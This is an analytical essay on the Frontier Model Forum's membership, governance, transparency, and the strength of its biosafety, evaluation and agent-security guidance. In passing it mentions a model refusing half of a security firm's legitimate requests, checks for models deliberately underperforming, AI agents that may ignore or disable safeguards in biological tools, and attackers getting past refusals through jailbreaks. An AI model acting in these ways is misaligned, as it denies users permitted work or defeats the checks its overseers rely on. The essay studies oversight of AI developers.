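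Legislators use a different test, the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), EU law singles out models at 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York use 10^26, ten times as much. A developer can estimate this total before anyone has tested the model, and the threshold doesn't change when rivals improve. But training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer that finds a more efficient way to train may produce a dangerous model below the legal threshold.

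The Forum's definition works well for choosing members who know the latest models, but less well for deciding whose models are dangerous. If a model released in 2025 could help an amateur make a biological weapon, an equally capable model released in 2027 could too. But the 2027 model's developer would fall outside the definition, because better models would have been on the market for over a year. Such developers may need the Forum's norms even more than its members do, particularly if they have fewer people working on safety.

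### The six members

The Frontier Model Forum's current members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Chris Meserole named the same six in the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026. The Forum's *Publications* page, which also lists its news, shows no announcement of a new member after Amazon and Meta.

Meta was less visible that autumn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which sets out its scale for grading jailbreaks, included statements of support from executives at the other five firms but none from Meta. Tom's Hardware covered the scale on November 10, 2026. A missing statement is weak evidence, and there is no sign that Meta has left the Forum.

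xAI has been missing from the beginning. Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse*, written at the Forum's launch, noted that both it and Meta had been left out. Meta joined ten months later, while xAI is still outside. That doesn't mean the Forum rejected xAI, which may never have applied. A company might decline to join because it dislikes the fee, the company it would keep or the obligation to publish its safety guidelines.

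DeepSeek would face an additional obstacle because members share information about their models' vulnerabilities. American officials would probably object to members sharing this information with a Chinese competitor, however good its safety record. So the Forum would struggle to admit every frontier developer even if it wanted to.

### The case for a small club

A small group can agree on more than a large one. If every member had a veto and each had an independent 90% chance of accepting a burdensome norm, six members would all accept it 53% of the time, and twenty members only 12% of the time. Companies influence one another and the Forum may not require unanimity, but it is still hard to get many companies to agree.

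The type of norm affects how much this matters. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops shared standards for AI agents, reached 305 members in less than a year, including the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada. Much of its work concerns interoperability (getting different companies' systems to work together), where every member gains from agreeing on a common standard. If the same 305 members had to decide how long developers should test a model before release, many would want a weaker norm.

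Selective admission can also keep out companies that don't take safety seriously. Without the safety criterion, a developer with no evaluations could join, appoint a director and argue that evaluations are impractical. The other members might then agree to standards weak enough for the newcomer to meet. The American Petroleum Institute's standards drifted in the same direction.

Secrecy is the other reason to stay small. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards helps the engineers who must fix them, but it would help an attacker just as much. Six companies that have signed an agreement can share one more safely than 305 can. A firm is also more likely to admit an embarrassing flaw to a few peers than to a large audience.

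### Who is missing

The groups without a seat know different things and have different things to lose, so adding one would not make up for leaving out another.

Rival developers would lose money if regulators adopted norms that only the largest firms could afford. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, similarly worries that the leading developers' calls for stricter safety could let them set the rules for everyone else. Rivals outside the Forum can also weaken its norms without meaning to. If the six members agreed to test their models for three months before release, xAI and DeepSeek could use those months to win customers. The members would expect this and might settle for three weeks instead. A small group can agree on a strict norm more easily, but its members may also lose more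 by following it.

Open-weight developers release models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. They can't watch for suspicious users or withdraw a model after someone finds a jailbreak, so a norm that relies on monitoring accounts is of little use to them. They have some representation in the Forum, because Meta has released open-weight models for years and other members have released some too. But a company like DeepSeek, whose business is built around open weights, has different interests from one that sells most of its AI through its own services. It would probably notice sooner if a norm depended on the unstated assumption that the developer could always switch the model off.

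Deployers are the hospitals, banks and software companies that build products on frontier models. They see how safeguards affect ordinary work. A security company that tests its clients' networks might find that a model refuses half of its legitimate requests. Deployers might therefore push for weaker safeguards in some places and stronger ones in others. Amazon and Microsoft have many deployers as customers and hear their complaints, but they also sell their own models.

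The exposed public has the most at stake and, of all the absent groups, the clearest reason to object to a safeguard that is too weak. If an attacker releases a virus in a city with a model's help, the residents bear the harm but pay nothing towards testing the model. All six directors work for companies that pay for testing and bear only part of the harm. Britain's workplace safety regulator partly addresses this problem by including unions in its discussions of good practice. The people exposed to frontier models have no union, but patient groups, local health officials or consumer organisations could speak for some of them.

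Outsiders can contribute in some ways. The Frontier Model Forum invites external biosafety experts to its working group on biological risk, whose meetings helped inform three of its briefs. It has also asked the public to comment on its jailbreak scale, though it will review the comments in consultation with its members. Invited experts can correct factual errors, such as a mistaken claim about how viruses spread, but the Forum chooses them, and they don't necessarily represent the people who live near laboratories.

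### The advisory board

In July 2023, the founders promised that the Forum would establish an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy and priorities, with members from diverse backgrounds and perspectives. They also planned to consult governments and civil society within weeks on the Forum's design. The Forum repeated both promises on an early web page, *Our purpose*.

The Forum appears never to have set up the advisory board. Its list of news, which runs from its launch to 2026, covers its executive director, new members and grants, but no advisory board. Its annual report for fiscal 2024 and 2025 doesn't mention one, and its account of its governance includes only the executive director and the operating board of member representatives. The Forum could have appointed advisers without announcing it, but that would do little to reassure outsiders.

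The explanation may be innocent, since the Forum had very few staff at first and an advisory board takes time to recruit and run. Technical working groups may also have seemed more useful to a small staff than a panel of eminent people who met twice a year. However, the Forum has since had enough staff to publish dozens of documents and manage a research fund.

If an advisory board had seen drafts before publication and published its own comments, readers would have known when the Forum rejected advice to make a norm stricter, even though the board could not have overruled the directors.

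### The counter-terrorism forum

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) shows what such a committee might achieve. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 to keep terrorist material off their platforms. Its main tool is a shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of images and videos. When one company finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database, and the others can check their own uploads for a match without needing a copy of the video. Each company decides what to do with the material it finds.

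For its first few years GIFCT was mostly an arrangement among the companies. In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Governments put heavy pressure on the platforms, and that September the companies announced that GIFCT would become a separate organisation. In 2020 it appointed its own executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, who had run the US National Counterterrorism Center. It also set up an Independent Advisory Committee of government officials, representatives of international organisations, academics and civil society groups.

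GIFCT has grown from four members to more than two dozen. It can admit small companies because it has no equivalent of the 12-month rule. An applicant needs suitable policies, such as a ban on terrorist content, a way to handle reports of illegal activity, regular transparency reports and a public commitment to human rights. Companies that fall short can get help from Tech Against Terrorism, which mentors smaller platforms. This help is useful because terrorists whom YouTube removes can move to a smaller site. A person who wants help with a weapon can likewise switch to a less careful developer's model, which is a reason for the Frontier Model Forum to help developers that don't yet meet its safety criterion.

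The advisory committee advises on GIFCT's strategy and priorities and can comment on its performance. The founding companies kept their seats on the operating board, which makes the decisions, and the committee can't force them to adopt its advice or open the database. Its advantage over a private group of consultants is that its members are publicly known and have their own reputations, so several resignations in protest would embarrass the companies.

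In 2020 Human Rights Watch and other rights organisations wrote to Rasmussen with concerns about GIFCT's transparency and the role of governments on its advisory committee. They feared that officials could use a private body to get lawful speech removed without going through a court. Outsiders also couldn't properly check the database for mistakes, such as a video that a human rights group had posted as evidence of a war crime. One company's mistake could spread to every platform that relied on the fingerprint.

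In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that cooperation among platforms can extend the largest companies' power over smaller ones and give their decisions an unearned appearance of legitimacy. Adding members doesn't solve this problem if the newcomers simply adopt the founders' judgements, and an advisory committee can make it worse if the public believes the committee controls decisions that it only advises on.

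## How the Forum decides what counts as good practice

An outsider can piece together most of the steps by which the Forum produces a document, but can't tell who has the final say.

### From working group to publication

Staff from the member firms usually start the work on a Frontier Model Forum document. In an August 2024 progress update, the Forum described a standing group of biosafety experts and another of people who lead work on cyber threats and evaluations. It had also begun bringing together the firms' cybersecurity experts to discuss how to protect the models themselves. These specialists know far more than most policy directors about what a test can and can't detect.

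The Forum also consults outsiders, though more in some fields than in others. It invited biosecurity researchers from universities, industry and government to workshops, and outside experts later joined its bi-monthly meetings on biology. It based its first guidance on testing models, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, on interviews and workshops with member-firm staff, and promised to include outside views "where possible". A month later, it described the series that includes this guidance as drawing on external workshops too.

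Forum staff probably do most of the drafting. In its first tax return, which Siviq republishes, the Forum reported that it had developed the briefs itself and hosted working groups with the member firms. But the Forum did not specify who writes each document. It had only one or two staff in its first year, so it may well have borrowed text from the firms' experts.

Review is the last step before publication. The Forum commits on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page to publishing only after "careful review and deliberation by domain experts", because a paper about how AI might help someone make a biological weapon could itself help them. It also promises careful review on its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page, but doesn't say who the reviewers are. Neither page explains whether the board must approve a document or whether one firm can insist on removing a sentence.

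In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), for example, readers can trace some claims to their sources but not others. The Forum divides the risks into two groups: AI could let novices do what only experts can do now, and it could let experts build something worse. It attributes this division to conversations with unnamed experts, so outsiders can't check what they said or whether some of them disagreed. The brief also warns that AI agents may ignore or disable safeguards inside a biological tool. For that warning, the Forum cites a publicly available paper that the research organisation RAND published only 11 days before the brief came out.

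### What the Forum does not publish

The Frontier Model Forum's public pages contain no bylaws or board voting rules. If a simple majority is enough, four firms can publish a brief that the other two dislike. If the board needs unanimity, any one firm can block a brief, so the staff have to write something that the most reluctant firm will accept.

The IRS asks non-profits how they make their governing documents available to the public. In the return that Siviq republishes, the Forum pointed to new information about membership and governance on its website but didn't say that the public could read its bylaws.

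The Forum also does not publish the membership of its working groups. It does name people who speak for it in public, and it thanked ten panellists by name for an event it held in Paris in February 2025. Some experts on biological weapons might reasonably prefer to stay anonymous, but the Forum could still list their institutions. Readers would then know whether "external experts" meant, for example, a dozen university virologists or two consultants.

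The Frontier Model Forum lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, all of them finished documents. Its draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which it has opened to public comment, is a welcome exception.

The Forum has published no record of dissent with any of these documents and has announced no way to appeal. It told the IRS that it keeps minutes of board and committee meetings, so it may hold a private record of some disagreements. Someone who thinks a brief is wrong can write to the staff, but no published rule requires a reply. The Forum may have internal rules on these points, but outsiders can't rely on rules they haven't seen.

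### The tests for formal standards

Standards organisations have argued for decades about how to stop one group from writing the rules for everyone else. Three sets of tests are particularly useful here.

In Circular A-119, the White House's Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. It expects the bodies that develop these standards to have five features: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus.

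In 2000, the World Trade Organization (WTO) committee on technical barriers to trade adopted six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. WTO members must generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so governments have a reason to care how a body produced its standard.

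The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that develop American standards. Its balance rule sorts voters into interest categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. The usual limit is that no category may hold more than a third of the votes on a safety standard, or a majority on any other standard. (ANSI describes these as the historical criteria for balance, which leaves some room for exceptions.)

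The Forum's board consists of six representatives of AI developers. If an accredited committee treated AI developers as one category and gave each of the Forum's six members a vote on a safety standard, it would need at least 12 other voters, perhaps from hospitals, insurers, universities and city governments.

| Test | What it requires | How the Forum compares |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (OMB, WTO) | Interested parties can take part without discrimination | Outsiders join working groups by invitation |
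| Balance and impartiality (OMB, ANSI, WTO) | No single interest dominates | Developers hold every board seat |
| Due process (OMB) | Public procedures, notice, time to review drafts, access to objections and a fair way to resolve them | No published procedures, and one draft open for comment |
| Appeals (OMB) | Someone impartial hears complaints about procedure | No published process |
| Consensus (OMB, WTO) | General agreement after fair consideration of objections | Agreement mainly among members, with no public record of objections |
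| Transparency (WTO) | Early notice of planned work and time for written comments | Finished documents are public, but most drafts are not |
| Effectiveness and relevance (WTO) | Standards that meet real needs and keep up with science | Strong, because staff who test the newest models take part |
| Coherence (WTO) | No needless overlap or conflict with other standards | Good, since the Forum favours building on existing standards |
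| Development (WTO) | Developing countries can take part effectively | All six members are American companies |

The Forum does well on tests of technical knowledge but badly on those that require outsiders to have power or information. Failing these tests breaks no rule, since the Forum doesn't claim to issue formal standards and OMB still allows agencies to use other kinds of guidance. But an official who treated a Forum brief as equivalent to a voluntary consensus standard would be crediting it with a process it hasn't gone through.

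### How companies have abused formal procedures

Good procedures don't guarantee an honest result. Two US Supreme Court cases show how companies with money at stake got around them.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler safety code, which 46 states had adopted by the time of *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler runs low on water. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, but in 1971 a smaller rival, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a version that used a time delay.

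A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME about time delays. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to the same chairman, and ASME's procedures let him answer without consulting the full subcommittee. He drafted a reply implying that a time delay could be dangerous, and ASME sent it on its own stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

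The Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, even though the volunteers had acted for their own purposes and ASME had gained nothing. The volunteers had appeared to speak with ASME's authority, so customers believed the letter. Without changing the published code, a few people had changed its practical meaning through an interpretation that suited one of them. The Forum could face a similar problem if companies began asking it informally whether a particular test satisfied one of its briefs.

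*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an open vote at the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many state and local governments adopt. Members were to vote at the 1980 annual meeting on whether to approve plastic conduit, tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. Plastic threatened sales of steel conduit, so steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Allied Tube alone signed up 155, including the wife of one of its sales directors. At the meeting, organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the recruits, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

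Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, appealed to the association's board. The board decided that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but hadn't broken them, so it rejected the appeal. Allied Tube later argued in court that it deserved the antitrust immunity companies have when they petition a government. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Allied Tube had an economic interest in the result and had helped make the decision inside a private association.

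Even ANSI's limit might not have saved the proposal. If all 230 recruits voted, they cast about 29% of the 784 votes, which is less than a third. The manoeuvre was possible because anyone willing to pay could join and vote. Outsiders couldn't pack the Forum's board this way, but the industry already holds every seat, so it can get its preferred answer without recruiting anyone.

Procedure still helped the companies that lost. Indian Head could point to a recorded vote and to the people who had organised it, and Hydrolevel could eventually trace ASME's letter to a competitor. If a Forum working group dropped a sentence recommending a safeguard that a smaller company sold, that company would probably never find out.

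### The case for a small private group

The Forum could fairly reply that it only prepares material for standards organisations, which can later apply their own procedures. In 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, asked for comments on the outline of a standard for testing AI. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum offered its technical reports as a source and asked NIST to extend existing international standards rather than replace them.

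Something similar is happening with frontier frameworks. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) told a House subcommittee that the Forum contributes to standards efforts and cited INCITS 594, a project to write an American standard for managing frontier AI risks. ANSI accredits INCITS, the committee in charge, and Meserole endorsed the project in ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). If the committee borrowed a threshold from a Forum report, a virologist or an insurer could raise an objection with the committee and would be entitled to an answer.

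Speed is another good argument for a small group. An international standard often takes about three years to develop, and by then the models it was written for would be badly out of date. Six companies can agree on interim guidance much sooner, and that guidance may be better than nothing even if it later needs correcting.

Some discussions also have to be confidential, because describing a jailbreak publicly would help attackers. Even in private, competitors have to be careful about what they tell one another, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law.

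These arguments don't justify all of the Forum's secrecy, though. Publishing a voting rule doesn't help attackers or slow anybody down. The Forum could also report that one firm considered a threshold too high and still keep the test results behind the disagreement private.

NIST does much more in public, even though its "zero drafts" are also only preparation for formal standards. NIST says it asks people which topics to choose, publishes a concept paper, proposes a first draft, revises it after further comments and then submits it to a standards organisation. It says the testing standard will go to INCITS's AI committee, which represents the United States in the international group that writes AI standards. The Forum may not have the staff for several rounds of consultation on every brief, but it could manage one round on the briefs it expects others to build on.

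Waiting until the formal stage also gives an advantage to whoever writes the first draft. In its comments to NIST, the Forum asked for more detail on marginal risk, the additional danger a model creates compared with tools people already have. The same people may take part whatever NIST's draft says, but if it adopts this approach, critics who prefer to measure total danger will have to persuade a committee to change the text, whereas the Forum's members will have to persuade the committee to add the approach if the draft leaves it out.

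### What "industry consensus" means

The Forum often presents its conclusions as a consensus. Consensus could mean that the firms agree about the evidence, or only that the Forum has found the minimum standard that every firm will accept.

Suppose six developers separately study how long testers need to find a new model's most dangerous capabilities, and all six arrive at between seven and nine weeks. Their agreement is good evidence that eight weeks is about right. Now suppose they have no such studies, and the longest they are willing to test is two, four, six, eight, ten and twelve weeks respectively. All six could sincerely endorse a recommendation to test for at least two weeks, but from that consensus an outsider would learn what the least willing company would accept and very little about the models.

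A consensus is more likely to be useful if the document setting it out includes evidence that would persuade someone who wasn't part of the discussions, and a finding that some members need to do more than they already do. Neither sign is conclusive, since six careful companies might already be doing enough.

The Frontier Model Forum sometimes describes limited agreement as consensus. In April 2025, it cited the publication of frontier frameworks by 12 major developers as proof of a growing industry consensus on responsible practices. But 16 companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. Getting many developers to write one is a real achievement, but companies can all publish frameworks and still disagree about what should be in them. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described an emerging consensus on several kinds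 of risk that frameworks should cover, but not on how much risk is too much.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) is the best test of how the Forum decides what counts as good practice, because it prints the six members' thresholds alongside the Forum's conclusion. The paper found that the firms used slight variations on one threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. But the members' policies in May 2025 differed in important ways.

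| Member firm | Whom the model helps | What the firm compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person who is not a subject expert | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or technology background | Online resources from 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | No baseline in the quoted threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Research or tools currently available |
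| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor at its "critical" level, a medium-skilled one at its "high" level | No baseline in the quoted threshold |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

The choice of baseline alone could reverse a decision. In a hypothetical example, novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure 40% of the time with a new model, 33% with other tools available today, 22% with online resources from 2023 and 15% with tools from 2021. The new model would add 7 percentage points by Amazon's baseline, 18 by Anthropic's and 25 by OpenAI's. Each company would then have to decide whether its own figure was "significant", a term the Forum admits nobody has defined.

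The firms also differ in how they describe the people a model might help. Someone with a year or two of university biology might be a novice to OpenAI and a medium-skilled actor to Microsoft. Even when the firms mean the same person, they may rate the risk differently. OpenAI rated help for novices as "high", below "critical", while Microsoft rated a significant reduction in the barriers for low-skilled actors as critical.

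The Forum acknowledges that there is full consensus only on the importance of measuring how much a model helps low-skilled people develop biological weapons. It also calls the right baseline for comparison an open question. A fixed year such as 2021 will eventually be out of date, but comparing each model with the latest alternatives can hide a growing danger if all the tools are becoming more dangerous.

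So the six firms had agreed on what to ask about a model, but not on which answer should make them act. This is closer to the minimum every member accepts than to agreement on the evidence. The method makes that result likely, because a list of what all six policies share leaves out anything that even one lacks. According to the Forum, four of the six also had additional thresholds, including some for models that help trained scientists or state weapons programmes. The consensus left these out, although an independent panel might have considered them just as important.

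Six companies that compete for customers and staff all identified help for novices as a serious danger, even though admitting it could cost them money. Their agreement is some evidence that the danger is serious, but weaker evidence than six independent findings would be, because the companies had read one another's policies and sat in the same working groups.

A few months later, the Forum used the word "consensus" more confidently, telling NIST in its comments that it was drawing on "the consensus we have developed" through its technical reports. In 2024, it had admitted that researchers had little scientific consensus to rely on when testing AI for safety. To learn what the members had agreed on since then, a NIST official would have to compare their policies one by one, as the biosafety brief allows readers to do.

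## What the Forum's documents ask of developers

The Forum's documents are less demanding of developers than the phrase "best practices" suggests. Most describe what the member firms do or list things a developer could do. Some contain recommendations, but an auditor would usually struggle to show that a developer had not followed one.

An auditor can report that a developer failed to follow guidance only if the guidance reads "developers should test for at least eight weeks", or something equally precise. If it reads "developers typically test for eight weeks", a developer that tested its new model for two weeks is just unusual, and if it reads "developers may test for eight weeks", that developer has just turned down an option.

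The Frontier Model Forum's main documents from 2025 are two briefs on biology and a series of technical reports on frontier frameworks. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers what developers should publish about their biological tests, and the other brief, on biosafety, covers when a model needs closer attention. The technical reports include *Frontier Capability Assessments*, on testing models, and *Third-Party Assessments*, on bringing in outside assessors.

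| Document | What it mainly does | Typical wording | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting tiers, March 2025 | Recommends | "should include" | Whether a public report covers certain items, with exceptions |
| Capability assessments, April 2025 | Describes methods and lists options | "common good practices" | Nothing definite |
| Biosafety thresholds, May 2025 | Describes a consensus, with some recommendations | "should be made on the basis of" | Whether the developer used more than one evaluation |
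| Risk taxonomy and thresholds, June 2025 | Surveys the members' policies | "a survey" | Nothing definite |
| Third-party assessments, August 2025 | Describes methods and lists options | "where appropriate" | Nothing definite |
| AI agents and biological tools, July 2026 | Mostly sets out risks and options | "may", "should at a minimum consider" | Whether the developer monitors agents differently from chatbots |

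None of the six sets a numerical minimum.

### Three ways to test a model

The Frontier Model Forum's report on capability assessments describes three ways to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. The one that requires the fewest resources is to compare the model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, it is probably no more dangerous. This comparison is much less helpful for a model that beats all its predecessors.

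In a bottleneck assessment, experts first identify what currently stops people from causing serious harm. If they think novices fail because they lack laboratory skills, the developer tests whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory work. The experts might pick the wrong obstacle, though. An attacker could also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical details, to get past an obstacle that neither model alone would get them past.

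The third method is a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a safe imitation of a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates is the most direct evidence of how much the model helps.

The good practices listed in the Forum's report include testing a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because attackers can often get past a model's refusals. The report also suggests checking whether a model is deliberately underperforming, and leaving a safety margin because users often find better ways to use a model after its release.

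The Forum calls the methods in its report a "snapshot of current practices" and lets developers choose among them. It adds that any method that "rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". A developer could skip threat simulations without departing from the report. By contrast, the Forum's frameworks page lists "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements" among the workstream's aims.

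### Applying the biosafety threshold

The biosafety brief shows how much the Forum leaves to a developer's judgement. To find out whether a model crosses the threshold of significant help for novices, the Frontier Model Forum suggests testing whether it is significantly better than other available resources at five tasks:

- generating or judging ideas for biological threats;
- helping someone acquire materials and equipment;
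- helping to design and formulate a weapon, for example by troubleshooting laboratory protocols;
- helping to release or deploy it;
- carrying out biological research on its own.

The Forum also matches methods to tasks. For example, it pairs benchmarks and sample laboratory tasks with autonomous research, and red-teaming by biosafety experts with generating ideas. For troubleshooting, it recommends uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't.

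A developer might run an uplift study with 100 novices, giving half of them the model and the internet and the other half only the internet. Suppose 14 of the 50 novices with the model (28%) and 9 of the 50 without it (18%) complete a harmless version of a dangerous procedure. The model seems to add 10 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about -6 to +26 points. The model might not help at all, or it might more than double the novices' success rate. With 500 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between about 5 and 15 points, but teaching 1,000 novices to work in a laboratory would be slow and expensive.

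Even a precise result would not settle the matter, because the Forum has not defined "significant" help. Its report on capability assessments offers expert performance as one possible yardstick. If novices using the model still perform well below that level, the developer can take this as evidence that the obstacle remains. Suppose trained biologists complete the same procedure 80% of the time. Two developers could follow the Forum's guidance and draw opposite conclusions from the same trial. One could conclude that its model had crossed the threshold because it raised the novices' success rate by more than half, and the other that its model had not because 28% is far below 80%.

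The Forum recommends that the developer base its decision on this result together with other evaluations and sources of evidence. This is the easiest part of the brief to audit, because a developer that relied on a single benchmark would clearly have departed from it. But the Forum also says that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough, so an auditor could not fault a developer for choosing two weak tests.

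If the developer decides the model has crossed the threshold, the Forum says the finding should mainly inform decisions about further risk assessments or safeguards. The developer does not have to delay the release or adopt any particular safeguard. The Forum reasons that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since a novice also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. That is a good reason to investigate further, but the brief contains no rule for when the developer must stop investigating and act.

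### How much risk is acceptable

A developer that adds safeguards must still decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers the safeguards, and the report on risk taxonomy and thresholds compares how member firms judge the remaining risk.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a careful company that compares its models with a fixed baseline may fall behind rivals that release similar models with weaker safeguards. Comparing each model with the latest tools instead allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If five models in a row each raise novices' success rate by 3 percentage points over the tools already available, each increase may look harmless, but together they raise the rate by 15 points.

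Several members also reserved the right to loosen their own commitments if rivals were less careful. In June 2025, OpenAI's policy let it relax its safeguards if another company had released a similar system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, then announce the change and remain more protective than its competitor. Anthropic similarly promised to remain more careful than the other developer and to push for regulation. Google said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

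The Forum wrote that decisions about acceptable risk require "inclusive public discourse" and input from a wide range of people, an important admission from an organisation without public representatives on its board. It did not choose a baseline, and the report therefore leaves a developer free to decide for itself that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Outside testers

Outside testers could limit that freedom. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum says they can check a developer's work, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

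An outside reviewer might rerun a test on a nearly identical version of the model, ask whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon, or examine the argument for releasing the model. The Forum warns reviewers to look for developers that ignore contradictory results or treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

But the Forum does not say that a developer must have any outside testing, or how much is enough. In a report on third-party assessment, it even allows "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" to carry out one form of assessment, so a developer could use its own employees and still cite the report.

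The Forum has some reasons for its caution. It notes that few organisations can do this work securely and that assessors' methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare. It describes its report as covering current practices "rather than prescribed standards", because no such standards existed. It planned another publication linking its terms to existing testing standards, but its list of publications up to July 2026 does not include one.

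### What developers should publish

The reporting brief is more prescriptive. The Forum sorts information about biological tests into three tiers: what developers can tell the public, what they should share only with trusted experts and agencies, and what they should keep private. The public tier includes the type of test, the expertise of any participants, how well humans performed, and the study's limitations. A report on a benchmark should also include one example question, with any dangerous details removed.

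An auditor could compare a developer's report with this list and easily see if it left out the study's limitations. However, the Forum calls its recommendations "general rather than absolute", and it marks four of the 11 items in the public tier, including the main findings and the names of the models tested, as depending on the test's results. If one of these four were missing, a reader could not tell whether the developer had withheld something dangerous or merely embarrassing.

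If a model crosses a dangerous threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Withholding details that an attacker could use makes sense, but the public may then learn least about the most dangerous models. Some experts wanted greater openness when a developer claims that its model *cannot* do something, partly so that outsiders could check the claim.

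The brief also contains the closest thing to a published dissent in the Forum's work. Many experts thought developers should disclose how they had enhanced a model for testing, such as by giving it extra tools or training. The Forum put this information in the second tier because there was not enough agreement to make it public. A footnote records the disagreement but does not identify who disagreed.

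Outside researchers have taken a stricter approach. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. All three reports came out in spring 2025, around the time of the Forum's brief, and each contained useful details that the others lacked. The Forum had not necessarily asked for those details, but the comparison shows how a common standard lets outsiders identify gaps.

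### The documents from 2026

In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum turned to a wider range of risks. It lists January publications on nuclear security and on whether developers can monitor a model's written reasoning, and its website now has a workstream on nuclear risk. In February it issued a technical report on cyber risk and a brief on adversarial distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model without permission. A July brief covers multilingual tests for weapons and cyber risks.

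The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is a "preliminary overview" of how to secure agents, covering the model itself, the software that runs it, the tools it can use and the limits on its actions. The Forum leaves these choices to developers, deployers and users "as appropriate", and notes that stronger security can make agents harder to use.

The July brief on agents and biological tools is slightly more demanding. The Frontier Model Forum says developers should "at a minimum consider" how mature a biological tool is and how the AI system using it behaves. A developer could probably satisfy this with a one-page memo. But the Forum also says monitoring for agents should be distinct from monitoring for chatbots, because signs of misuse may be spread across many actions instead of a single exchange. An auditor could check whether a developer had built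 separate monitoring, though not whether it was good enough.

The draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks comes closest to a measurable norm. It combines scores for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Frontier Model Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they do, outsiders could check a developer's rating by producing their own. But when the Forum announced the scale, it did not say how quickly a developer must fix a jailbreak with a high rating.

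### Did the recommendations cost the members anything?

A recommendation that would burden the member firms deserves more trust than an endorsement of what they already do. The biosafety brief is the best place to look for one because the Frontier Model Forum printed the members' own thresholds next to the consensus.

On a literal reading, the Forum's consensus threshold was stricter than Amazon's in one respect. Amazon's applied to a model that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, while the Forum's applied to significant help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a biological threat. A model that helped a novice grow a virus but not spread it could cross the Forum's threshold without crossing Amazon's. Like Amazon's, Microsoft's threshold for low-skilled actors covered both developing and delivering a weapon.

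This is the clearest case of a Forum norm going beyond a member's own policy, but it probably required very little of Amazon and Microsoft. The Forum treated their thresholds as slight variations on the consensus and did not ask them to change anything. Its threshold also leads only to a decision about whether to do more, while Amazon's policy provided for assessing whether safeguards had adequately reduced the risk. The Forum's comparison with "other available resources" was also looser than the fixed baselines that Anthropic and OpenAI had already adopted.

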